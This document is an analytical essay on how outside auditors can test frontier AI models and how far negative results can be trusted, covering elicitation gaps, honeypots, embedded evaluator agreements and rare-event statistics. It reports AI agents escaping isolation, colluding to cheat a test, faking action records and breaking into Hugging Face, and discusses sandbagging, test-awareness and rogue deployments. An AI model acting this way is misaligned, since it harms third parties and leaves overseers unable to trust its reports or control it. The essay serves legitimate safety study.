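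Threat modelling requires evaluators to think of every important way the model could cause harm. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found a gap of this sort in Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind reasoned that the model would need to understand its own situation and be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and its tests suggested that the model could not do both.

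The reviewers looked for cases of severe harm that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, someone had access to an important system and the ordinary checks failed. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so CrowdStrike is the better example. These accidents suggest that a model could fail every test of stealth and still cause severe harm if it had the wrong kind of access, though they don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

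**Proxy tasks.** Failing a proxy task is strong evidence that a model can't cause a harm only if every route to that harm requires the skill the task tests. Evaluators can choose suitable tasks by studying how human attackers work, but this helps less when the concern is an AI system acting by itself, because it might use methods that no human would. Even within one field, results on one kind of task may not carry over to others. The AI Security Institute found that models' performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area was not enough to judge the rest.

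Barrett and colleagues tried to judge how much DeepMind's proxy tasks had shown about a model's stealth. They found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked the stealth of top humans on those tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked it in real use. They did not quantify the support because their probability estimates were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

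For a negative result to be reliable, the evaluators have to elicit performance close to what the relevant user could get from the model. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) collects examples in which developers probably didn't do this. Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tasks from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, but METR had already got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on another AI research test, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72.

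Stein-Perlman also found that companies often did not explain why their results implied safety. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, yet OpenAI placed it below the threshold without saying what score would have changed that judgment. Stein-Perlman describes the elicitation examples, which date from mid-2025 or earlier, as cherry-picked, so they show that large errors happen but not how often. They also concern developers' own tests, which outside audits are partly meant to correct. The RE-Bench gap came to light because METR had tested the same model independently.

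Two more theoretical works set limits on what any behavioural test can prove. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves mathematically that a model with an ability can behave exactly like one without it, so a safety case based on behaviour alone has to assume that the model cooperates. In that analysis, trying harder to elicit the ability doesn't solve the problem, but an evaluator who can detect finer differences might. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that if a harmful response is rare enough, no feasible number of trials makes a clean result informative. The first result applies to an audit only if the model can conceal the ability that well, and the second only if the harmful response is that rare.

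### Tests of alignment are harder to interpret

Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic about tests of alignment than about tests of capability. Evaluators sometimes build "honeypots", situations in which a model appears able to misbehave undetected. Misbehaviour in a honeypot reveals a problem, but good behaviour has at least two explanations, since the model may be well intentioned or may have recognised the test.

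GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and METR took some comfort that OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If later models showed much less of this behaviour, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that without deep access to a company's internal systems, a traditional test before release cannot determine whether this has happened.

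A capability audit addresses an easier question, because the auditor can give the model good tools, hints and extra training and see whether it still fails. Deliberate underperformance connects the two problems, since a misaligned model may have a reason to hide what it can do. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that existing models were very unlikely to be capable of deliberate underperformance. METR's observations of GPT-5.6 Sol give auditors less reason to assume that this is still true.

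A negative result is better evidence about how people could misuse a model than about what the model might do on its own. Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluators assessing misuse need to consider only the abilities that people can draw out of a model. An AI system acting on its own, however, might use abilities that no evaluator had managed to find.

### Where the disagreement lies

Both sides accept that tests give lower bounds on a model's capabilities. METR's March 2024 guidance was meant to let a small team "meaningfully bound" catastrophic risk in about a month for a few million dollars, but METR conceded in it that it found it hard to put an upper limit on what users might achieve with clever prompts and tools. A lower bound can also be wrong, because a model that appears to succeed may have cheated. The AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*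 that it found cheating in all its capability evaluations.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that failing to find a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it, though they do not call negative results worthless. They accept that tests for misuse could work in principle, provided evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. They also recommend outside audits in which the auditor has the same access to the model as the developer.

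The two sides agree on more than the talk of upper bounds suggests. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know what a particular kind of attacker could get out of it, not the most that anyone ever could. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* proposes having a team of testers stand in for the user. If the testers are at least as good as the user, their failure limits what the user is likely to achieve.

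Testers can work without safeguards and train the model on the dangerous task, which most attackers cannot do unless they steal the model or its developer publishes it. But testers may have only a few weeks, while the public has months or years and can use tools that did not exist during the audit. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a state. An audit that finds no useful help for novices could therefore deserve weight, even if it would be weak evidence about a well-funded team of specialists. Anthropic's higher biological threshold concerns such teams, so a negative result there needs much stronger support.

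The remaining dispute is whether auditors can make sensitivity high and know that they have. People who rely on negative results can point to checks like METR's, in which more computing and different harnesses made little difference. METR's forecasts have also held up fairly well so far. Its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max projected a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and its standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol two months after that date was still lower, at 11.3 hours. This is weak support, given how uncertain that estimate was.

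Sceptics can reply that scores may level off because the evaluators have run out of ideas, even though the model could score higher. The Naptime result supports this, but it also shows that a better search can find what a poor one missed. It doesn't show how often a good search, by the standards of 2026, still misses a dangerous capability. Until someone measures that, the sceptics are right that a negative result can't provide a precise level of assurance, but they have not shown that every negative result is close to worthless.

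### What evidence would settle it

Trials on models known to have a dangerous capability would give the most direct evidence of how well audits detect one. If auditors found the capability in nearly all of these models, across different subject areas and kinds of model, sceptics would have to explain why a real case would be different. Frequent misses would mean past negative results deserved less trust than they received.

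Researchers could also retest models a year after they passed an audit, using newer tools. This would show how much more capability users could by then get from the models than the auditor found. The conservative thresholds that Goemans and colleagues propose could allow for the difference if it were usually small, but few practical safety margins would be large enough if jumps like the one from 5% to 71% were common.

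Results on proxy tasks need to be compared with what people can actually do. Goemans and colleagues say that a lack of reliable data on how much models help people weakens arguments like theirs. Anthropic's experience suggests that such data will often arrive too late for the model being tested, although it could still show which quick tests are worth using on the next one.

It also matters whether a model can hide an ability from an auditor with the freedom and time to train it. If further training reliably exposed the ability, the proof in *What Lies Beyond Perception* would be a weak practical objection to a well-equipped audit. If it did not, more effort from the auditor could make a negative result more convincing without making it any more likely to be true.

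## The case for auditing the developer's evidence and conduct

When METR examined GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had to rely on assurances from OpenAI that it could not verify. Seeing OpenAI's training records and talking to its engineers might have let METR check those assurances, even if more testing might not have. Because of gaps like this, some people want auditors to check a developer's claims, records and decisions as well as its finished model.

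METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report offers some precedent. METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. An auditor of a capability claim could use the same kinds of sources to find out which checkpoint the company supplied, what scores its staff got with their best harness, and whether anyone dropped a test after seeing the result.

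The hypothetical network audit shows how much the company's records could help. Its sensitivity was about 63%, partly because four conditions each had only a 90% chance of being met. Two of these were that the auditor received a version of the model with its full abilities, and that the auditor's harness and budget were adequate. If the records let the auditor raise the chance of each to 99%, the sensitivity would rise to about 76%. Records would do less to correct a poor choice of tasks, since a company can accurately record a test that used the wrong ones.

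### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because risk also depends on its hardware, security and how it makes decisions. A model can cause harm even if the company only uses it internally. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how far an audit's conclusion depends on trusting the company.

| Level | Trust in the company | What the auditor examines | What the conclusion supports |
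|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on what the company provides | Mainly a particular AI system | Claims about that system, if the company has been honest |
| AAL-2 | Less reliance on the company's statements | More non-public information, including about the company's practices | Broader claims about risk across the company |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Claims about the company as a whole, with more confidence |
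| AAL-4 | No need to assume that the company is honest | The same range, with evidence that would expose deception | The company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it for developers of advanced AI generally. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and called for research and pilot audits to make them workable at a reasonable cost. The difficulty is clearest at AAL-4, where an auditor who receives a set of test results would have to establish that the company had not hidden another set, even though the company runs the computers and keeps the logs.

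The levels describe how well an audit is protected against a misleading developer, which is only part of its sensitivity. An AAL-4 audit could still miss a dangerous capability if nobody, including the developer, had tested for it properly. Its conclusion could go out of date within days or weeks as the developer changes its systems. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to specify the conditions under which it is valid and to lapse automatically when they are no longer met.

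### Claims that an evaluator can try to disprove

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, published a framework for "claim-based" assessments in September 2026. The developer makes a specific claim, and the evaluator looks for evidence that it is false and publishes the result. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will examine four claims about subversion, which means a model covertly working against its developers' intentions:

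- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

Only one of these claims is about how the model performs on tests. To check the others, Apollo needs training data, logs of internal use and records from OpenAI's monitoring systems. A developer could break down a capability claim in the same way. It might claim that none of its internal tests, published or not, produced a score above a stated level, and that none of the experts it consulted thought the model had crossed the threshold. A single document could disprove either claim. Finding no such document would be another negative result, and its value would depend on how much the auditor could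 search.

*We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (Apollo, 2026) argues for examining the training process because a model might show a worrying tendency halfway through training that later training hides without removing. An evaluator could look for this by testing intermediate checkpoints, inspecting the training data and rewards, or reviewing what staff did when they saw something wrong. For example, staff who notice alarming reasoning might train the model on examples of nicer-looking reasoning. Each correction may be sensible, but after enough of them the model may have learned only not to show what the staff were looking for. This matters for capability tests too, because a model that hides its reasoning could underperform without leaving a visible trace.

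Such assessments could run alongside training, so they need not delay a release. They could also give an evaluator much longer than the few days SecureBio got with Astra. But Apollo Research is very uncertain whether this kind of deception is much easier to detect during training, and it acknowledges that nobody yet knows which corrections are acceptable. It also plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it stands to benefit if they become standard.

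### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, and some had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They found a way to exchange messages, began working together on ways to cheat, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

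OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, carried out the work for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. They had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including the models' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

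About 1,200 agents had used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than steal answers. Within hours they had found a way to produce the answers, but they wrongly assumed the scoring would include a check on how they got them. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of an agent's actions, though all the faking METR found was on a small scale.

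The most important finding for an auditor of dangerous capabilities may be what the group achieved together. METR thinks that an agent of similar ability working alone, even for a long time, probably could not have reached the same milestones. A test that runs one copy of a model at a time would miss this.

Apollo Research argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. METR's findings mostly support this. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so an audit of released products would not have covered that model. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

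The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for the other 5%. METR's conventional evaluation in June had already detected that model's tendency to cheat, although it had not shown what hundreds of agents with that tendency might do. Access alone also might not have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI's own staff had access to the training records and did not prevent it.

The investigation had a narrow scope. OpenAI set the dates, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions to cover. The questions left out the agents' earlier conduct in training, their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and how training had produced the behaviour. METR could not run experiments on the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and restricted. The three people investigating also had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though copies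 of that model had taken part in the attack. At one point it missed a large amount of data, and it often adopted the perspective of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

METR measured how complete its evidence was. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limitations of that set, OpenAI searched more broadly and supplied 1,196, some of which overlapped with the first set. METR then took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the action that had produced each one. It estimated that it had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and records of a bit over 90% of the activity itself. An auditor of a capability claim could similarly pick test runs at random from the developer's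 computing logs and check whether it had received the results.

### The terms for embedded evaluators

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* sets out the terms that Anthropic and METR agreed to in October 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length from the terms that OpenAI and Apollo announced in November.

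| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | The four claims about subversion |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
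| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports with Apollo's own conclusions |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, such as customer data and legally privileged information | Confidential information, which can include evidence for a conclusion |
| Response to a redaction | METR can dispute it publicly without revealing what is missing | Apollo can explain how it affects the conclusions |

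OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But it can withhold material from Apollo for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It can also ask to delay publication, as it said in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). A delay could matter a great deal if people rely on a developer's claim in the meantime.

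Apollo also cannot publish anything an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI against mistaken remarks, but it could also keep a well-founded warning out of the report. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least report the refusal.

OpenAI's other three arrangements are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and it cannot publish results about models used only internally. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices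 and commitments.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says the arrangements fall short. Only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

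The terms have already improved in one respect. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot at OpenAI in July and August. METR and Redwood Research wrote a 61-page internal report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they were not allowed to disclose redactions independently.

SecureBio, the evaluator working most directly on a dangerous-capability claim at Anthropic, has much weaker rights than METR. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report with the lowest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in that tier need Anthropic's approval to publish, according to NDTV. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. Until then, if SecureBio publishes nothing critical, readers cannot tell whether it found no problems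 or Anthropic withheld approval.

### Money, staff and the company's own records

An evaluator that depends on a developer for money may hesitate to criticise it. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its embedded work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

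An evaluator can be funded independently and still depend on the developer's cooperation. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could itself have paid for the $400,000 of computing in the Hugging Face investigation. But it also needed OpenAI to open its offices and files, and to let it use GPT-5.6 Sol much faster than the normal limits allowed. Developers also choose which evaluators to admit. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts that would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

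The small number of evaluators is another problem. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell expects METR's team to spend most of its time just keeping up with the internal documents, and some of them will go unread. Six people can probably check a few narrow claims about one model, but narrow claims make it easier for a serious problem to fall outside the scope, as the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems did in METR's investigation.

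Perhaps the hardest problem is that auditors can only inspect what the company has recorded. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and open the most serious incidents to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. Auditors can also compare the company's account with outside records. For example, OpenAI told METR that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July, and Hugging Face separately reported cutting off the agents' access that day. Capability audits will rarely have such outside records, because tests inside a company usually leave no trace elsewhere.

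Developers object that outsiders might leak trade secrets. This concern is reasonable, since METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Apollo Research suggests keeping large datasets on the developer's computers and limiting how much data can leave them. That would not protect secrets an evaluator can remember, such as a model's design. Confidentiality agreements are the usual safeguard for those.

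### How METR states doubts about its own evidence

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, shows how an auditor can tell readers about weaknesses in its position. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against the companies' efforts to find and stop it. METR expected the second part of this conclusion to weaken substantially within months.

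The companies had no right to approve the report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. However, METR says that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability, and it gives several reasons:

- Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone.
- Companies could remove or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
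- METR wanted to keep good relations with the companies, which affected the design of the pilot and how hard it resisted redactions.
- It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

METR stands by its conclusions despite these compromises. Because METR disclosed them, readers can allow for them, but they can't calculate by how much. The right to leave silently is especially awkward because a company that expected a damaging finding could have withdrawn without readers knowing it had ever taken part. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, the published findings will make the industry look better than it is, even if every statement in the report is true.

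## How many trials are enough

An auditor with access to a developer's records can see which tests the developer ran, but someone still has to run enough of them. A model might complete a serious attack only once in a thousand attempts, and a patient attacker can make a thousand attempts. People who rely on negative results and people who distrust them disagree about whether a realistically sized audit could rule out such a rare success. Much of the answer is arithmetic, and it is very different for common and rare successes.

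### What a run of failures can rule out

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt. The probability that it fails n times in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor who has seen n failures and no successes can use this to set an upper limit on p. By convention, the limit is the value of p at which (1 − p)ⁿ equals 0.05, because any larger p would give such a run a less than 5% chance.

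Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n. This is the "rule of three", familiar from medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs applies the rule to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If a model complies with none of them, the rule gives an upper limit on its compliance rate of 3/520, or about 0.6%. The exact calculation gives 0.57%, or one in 174. The same arithmetic applies when counting completed attacks instead of compliance.

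| Trials without a success | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance of seeing no success if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 97% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Below 0.01% |

In the hypothetical network audit, the developer claimed that the model would succeed in fewer than one attempt in ten. Thirty failures give an upper limit of 9.5% on the success rate, which is just enough to support that claim. They would be almost no use for checking a claim of fewer than one in a thousand.

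The upper limit is not an estimate of the true rate, which could be zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when no harmful samples turn up, the standard exact method can only return a lower limit of zero. An auditor therefore can't tell from a clean result whether a model lacks an ability or rarely shows it.

A success rate of 0.5% matters little if the first failure alerts the defenders, but an attacker who can try 1,000 times unnoticed can expect five successes.

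A single trial can miss behaviour that a model shows only rarely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when sampled once per request, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 18%. These results concern rare willingness to help rather than rare ability, so they don't show how often a model succeeds at a difficult attack by luck.

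### Repeated runs on the same tasks

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent. Designing a new task usually costs much more than running an old one again, so auditors repeat tasks. Suppose an auditor runs each of 50 tasks ten times. If some tasks suit the model and others don't, the ten runs of a task will tend to succeed or fail together, and the tenth will add little information to the first nine.

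Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which is 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. Here m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always agree. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. Dividing the 500 runs by 3.7 gives an effective sample of about 135 independent trials. By the rule of three, the upper limit after a clean result rises from 0.6% to 2.2%.

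Running each task 100 times would only raise the effective sample from 135 to 163, and no number of repeats could raise it above 167 (50 divided by 0.3). Running 500 different tasks once each would give an effective sample of 500.

The design effect is an approximation, as Kaur warns, and it can set the upper limit too high when the count is zero. A fuller calculation gives each task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution with the same correlation of 0.3. For the 50 tasks, this gives an upper limit of about 1.4%, still more than double the figure for independent runs.

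The network audit has the same problem, since its 30 runs are six on each of five networks. If the correlation is again 0.3, they are equivalent to only 12 independent runs. If all 30 runs were independent, the audit would miss a model that succeeds once in ten attempts 4% of the time. With the correlation, it would miss the model 28% of the time by the design effect, or 18% by the fuller calculation. Even at 18%, the audit's overall sensitivity falls from 63% to about 54%. One run on each of 30 networks would avoid the loss, but the auditor would have to build 30 networks instead of five.

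Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 gives a real example of correlated runs. Kaur notes that Anthropic took five answers to each of 328 prompts and flagged four prompts, on one of which the model misbehaved in about half of its answers. Because Anthropic counted prompts, readers can estimate the share of prompts that cause misbehavior (between 0.3% and 3.1%, with 95% confidence) but not the share of answers that contain it. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) avoids counting correlated runs as independent by treating all the runs of one test item as a single outcome.

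Repeating trials is more useful for comparing models. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a worked example in which sampling more answers per question cut the smallest difference an evaluator could reliably detect from 13.2% to 7.5%. Averaging more answers reduces the random variation in each question's score, but it can't make up for a narrow choice of questions.

### The likelihood ratio of a clean result

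Readers need a likelihood ratio, not just an upper limit, to judge how far a clean result (n failures in a row) should change their minds. Suppose a dangerous model succeeds on each trial with probability p₁ and an acceptable one with probability p₀. The probability of a clean result is (1 − p₁)ⁿ for the dangerous model and (1 − p₀)ⁿ for the acceptable one, so the likelihood ratio is [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ.

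Kaur assumes that an acceptable model has half the success rate of a dangerous one. Seeing no successes in 520 trials then has a likelihood ratio of 0.07 if the dangerous rate is 1%, and 0.77 if it is 0.1%. A reader who starts with a 20% probability that the model is dangerous would lower it to about 2% in the first case, but only to 16% in the second.

The ratios depend on the success rate assumed for the acceptable model. If it never succeeds, they become 0.005 and 0.59, and the second lowers the reader's probability to 13%. That is a little better, but 520 trials are still a weak test for a one-in-a-thousand success rate. If the two models' success rates are nearly equal, the ratio stays close to 1 for any practical number of trials, so no audit can cleanly separate a model just above a threshold from one just below it.

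The formula also gives the number of trials needed for a clean result of a chosen strength. These figures again assume that the acceptable rate is half the dangerous one:

| Reduction in the odds of danger | Dangerous rate 1% | Dangerous rate 0.1% | Dangerous rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 2 | 138 trials | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| By a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| By a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

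How strong the result has to be depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one. A regulator might think it is 100 times as bad. If that regulator starts from even odds that the model is dangerous, the result has to cut those odds by a factor of 100 before the regulator approves a release. A factor of 25 is enough if the starting probability of danger is 20%.

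Kaur defines an "evidential ceiling" as the most that one result can shift the odds within a given budget. With a budget of 100,000 trials, a clean result can't halve the odds if the dangerous rate is below about one in 72,000. Kaur argues that auditors should stop asking for bigger benchmarks when the rate is that low and rely on other kinds of evidence. Clean results can be strong evidence at higher rates, so Kaur considers it an overcorrection to call safety benchmarks worthless.

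A budget of 100,000 runs is realistic for single questions but not for long tasks. METR's time-horizon measurements use about 1,000 runs in total. With 1,000 independent runs, the boundary would be about one in 720, so a clean result could provide very little evidence about an attack that works once in a thousand attempts.

### Tests that separate dangerous models from safe ones

An auditor can also strengthen a negative result without running more trials, for example by having an expert spend a week trying to get an attack out of the model instead of giving it a fixed list of tasks. Let q₁ be the probability that such a campaign succeeds with a dangerous model, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds with a safe one. A failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). This is the same formula as for a negative swab test, because q₁ is the campaign's sensitivity and 1 − q₀ is its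 specificity.

Kaur gives an example with invented figures. If a campaign succeeds with 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a single failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.11. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to match that if the dangerous rate were 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeds with 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones, one failure has a ratio of 0.67, and five independent failures together are weaker evidence than one failure of the first campaign. Kaur concludes that the attack success rate, which evaluators commonly report, is the wrong measure of a test's worth, because a high rate on dangerous models means little if the rate on safe ones is just as high.

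For a negative result, though, the ratio of the two failure rates matters more than the gap between the success rates. Suppose 99% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones complete an easy test. The gap is only 39 points, but a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.01/0.4, or 0.025, which is much stronger evidence that a model is safe than a ratio of 0.11. This supports the advice from McCaslin and colleagues to test a claim of inability with tasks easier than the real one.

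Auditors also have to count a whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert tries 100 prompts, choosing each in light of the last. A second trial requires a different expert to start again without the first expert's notes. Kaur says that almost no laboratory reports q₁.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The algebra is correct, but it relies on assumptions that the auditor has to defend separately. One is that the trials are independent once the success rate is fixed, which repeated tasks violate. Another is that the auditor drew the tasks fairly from the situations the claim covers.

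Kaur checked how well two common sets of harmful prompts represent real use. The prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to 9,089 queries from real users. But most real users are not attackers, so this doesn't show how much the prompts differ from what attackers would write. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to measure that difference.

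The most important assumption is that nothing hides the capability from every trial at once. Let c be the probability that something, such as a broken harness, does hide it, and suppose that a safe model never succeeds. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then c + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ. As n grows, the second term approaches zero and the ratio approaches c.

The network audit's sensitivity could never exceed 66%, so c, the chance of missing a real danger however many trials are run, is about 0.34. If the initial probability of danger is 20%, an unlimited number of clean runs would lower it only to about 8%. A model that recognised the test and chose to fail would have the same effect as a broken harness, because a single decision would determine every result. Beyond a certain point, an auditor gains more by reducing c than by adding trials.

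### Finding rare successes with fewer trials

Statisticians can estimate how often rare events happen without waiting for them to occur. Angell and colleagues use a method called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect its answers, and correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 50 times as likely as the original to produce a particular answer, that answer counts as one-fiftieth of an occurrence.

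With this method, Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

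An auditor needs access to the model's internals to use this method. It also works by making the model more willing, and no known adjustment similarly makes a model more skilled at attacking networks. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the unaltered model and regularly shifts effort towards partly written answers that look more likely to end in the rare event.

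A related approach breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Suppose the model reaches stage four of the network attack in 10% of runs and, when the auditor starts it at stage four, finishes in 1% of runs. Its overall success rate is then about 0.1%. The auditor could probably detect this with a few hundred runs of each half, but would need thousands of runs of the whole attack. The estimate is good only if the auditor's starting point resembles the position the model would have reached by itself.

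These shortcuts can also falsely reassure auditors. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that one method, which searches for inputs that trigger the event, often finds none for the rarest targets and returns an estimate of zero. An auditor could easily mistake that estimate for evidence of safety.

### How far over the threshold a model must be

An audit usually includes tests of varying difficulty, so its detection limit can be expressed as how far past the threshold a model must be before the audit will probably detect it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) offers a theoretical model of this. It places danger on a single scale and assigns each point a test sensitivity, r, the rate at which the tests detect ability at that level. Only tests between the threshold and the AI model's true level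 can detect a crossing, because the AI model always fails tests above its true level, and passing a test below the threshold doesn't show that it has crossed the threshold.

We can find the chance of detection by dividing the scale between the threshold and the model's true level into thin slices of width du. The tests in each slice detect the model with probability r(u) du and miss it with probability 1 − r(u) du. Multiplying the miss probabilities across all the slices gives exp(−∫r(u) du), with the integral taken over the same range, so the chance of detection is 1 − exp(−∫r(u) du).

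If the sensitivity is a constant 2 per unit and the model is 0.5 units over the threshold, the integral is 1 and the audit catches the model 63% of the time. For a 95% chance, the integral has to reach about 3, so the model must be about 1.5 units over. The 3 is the same as in the rule of three, because both come from e⁻³ being about 0.05.

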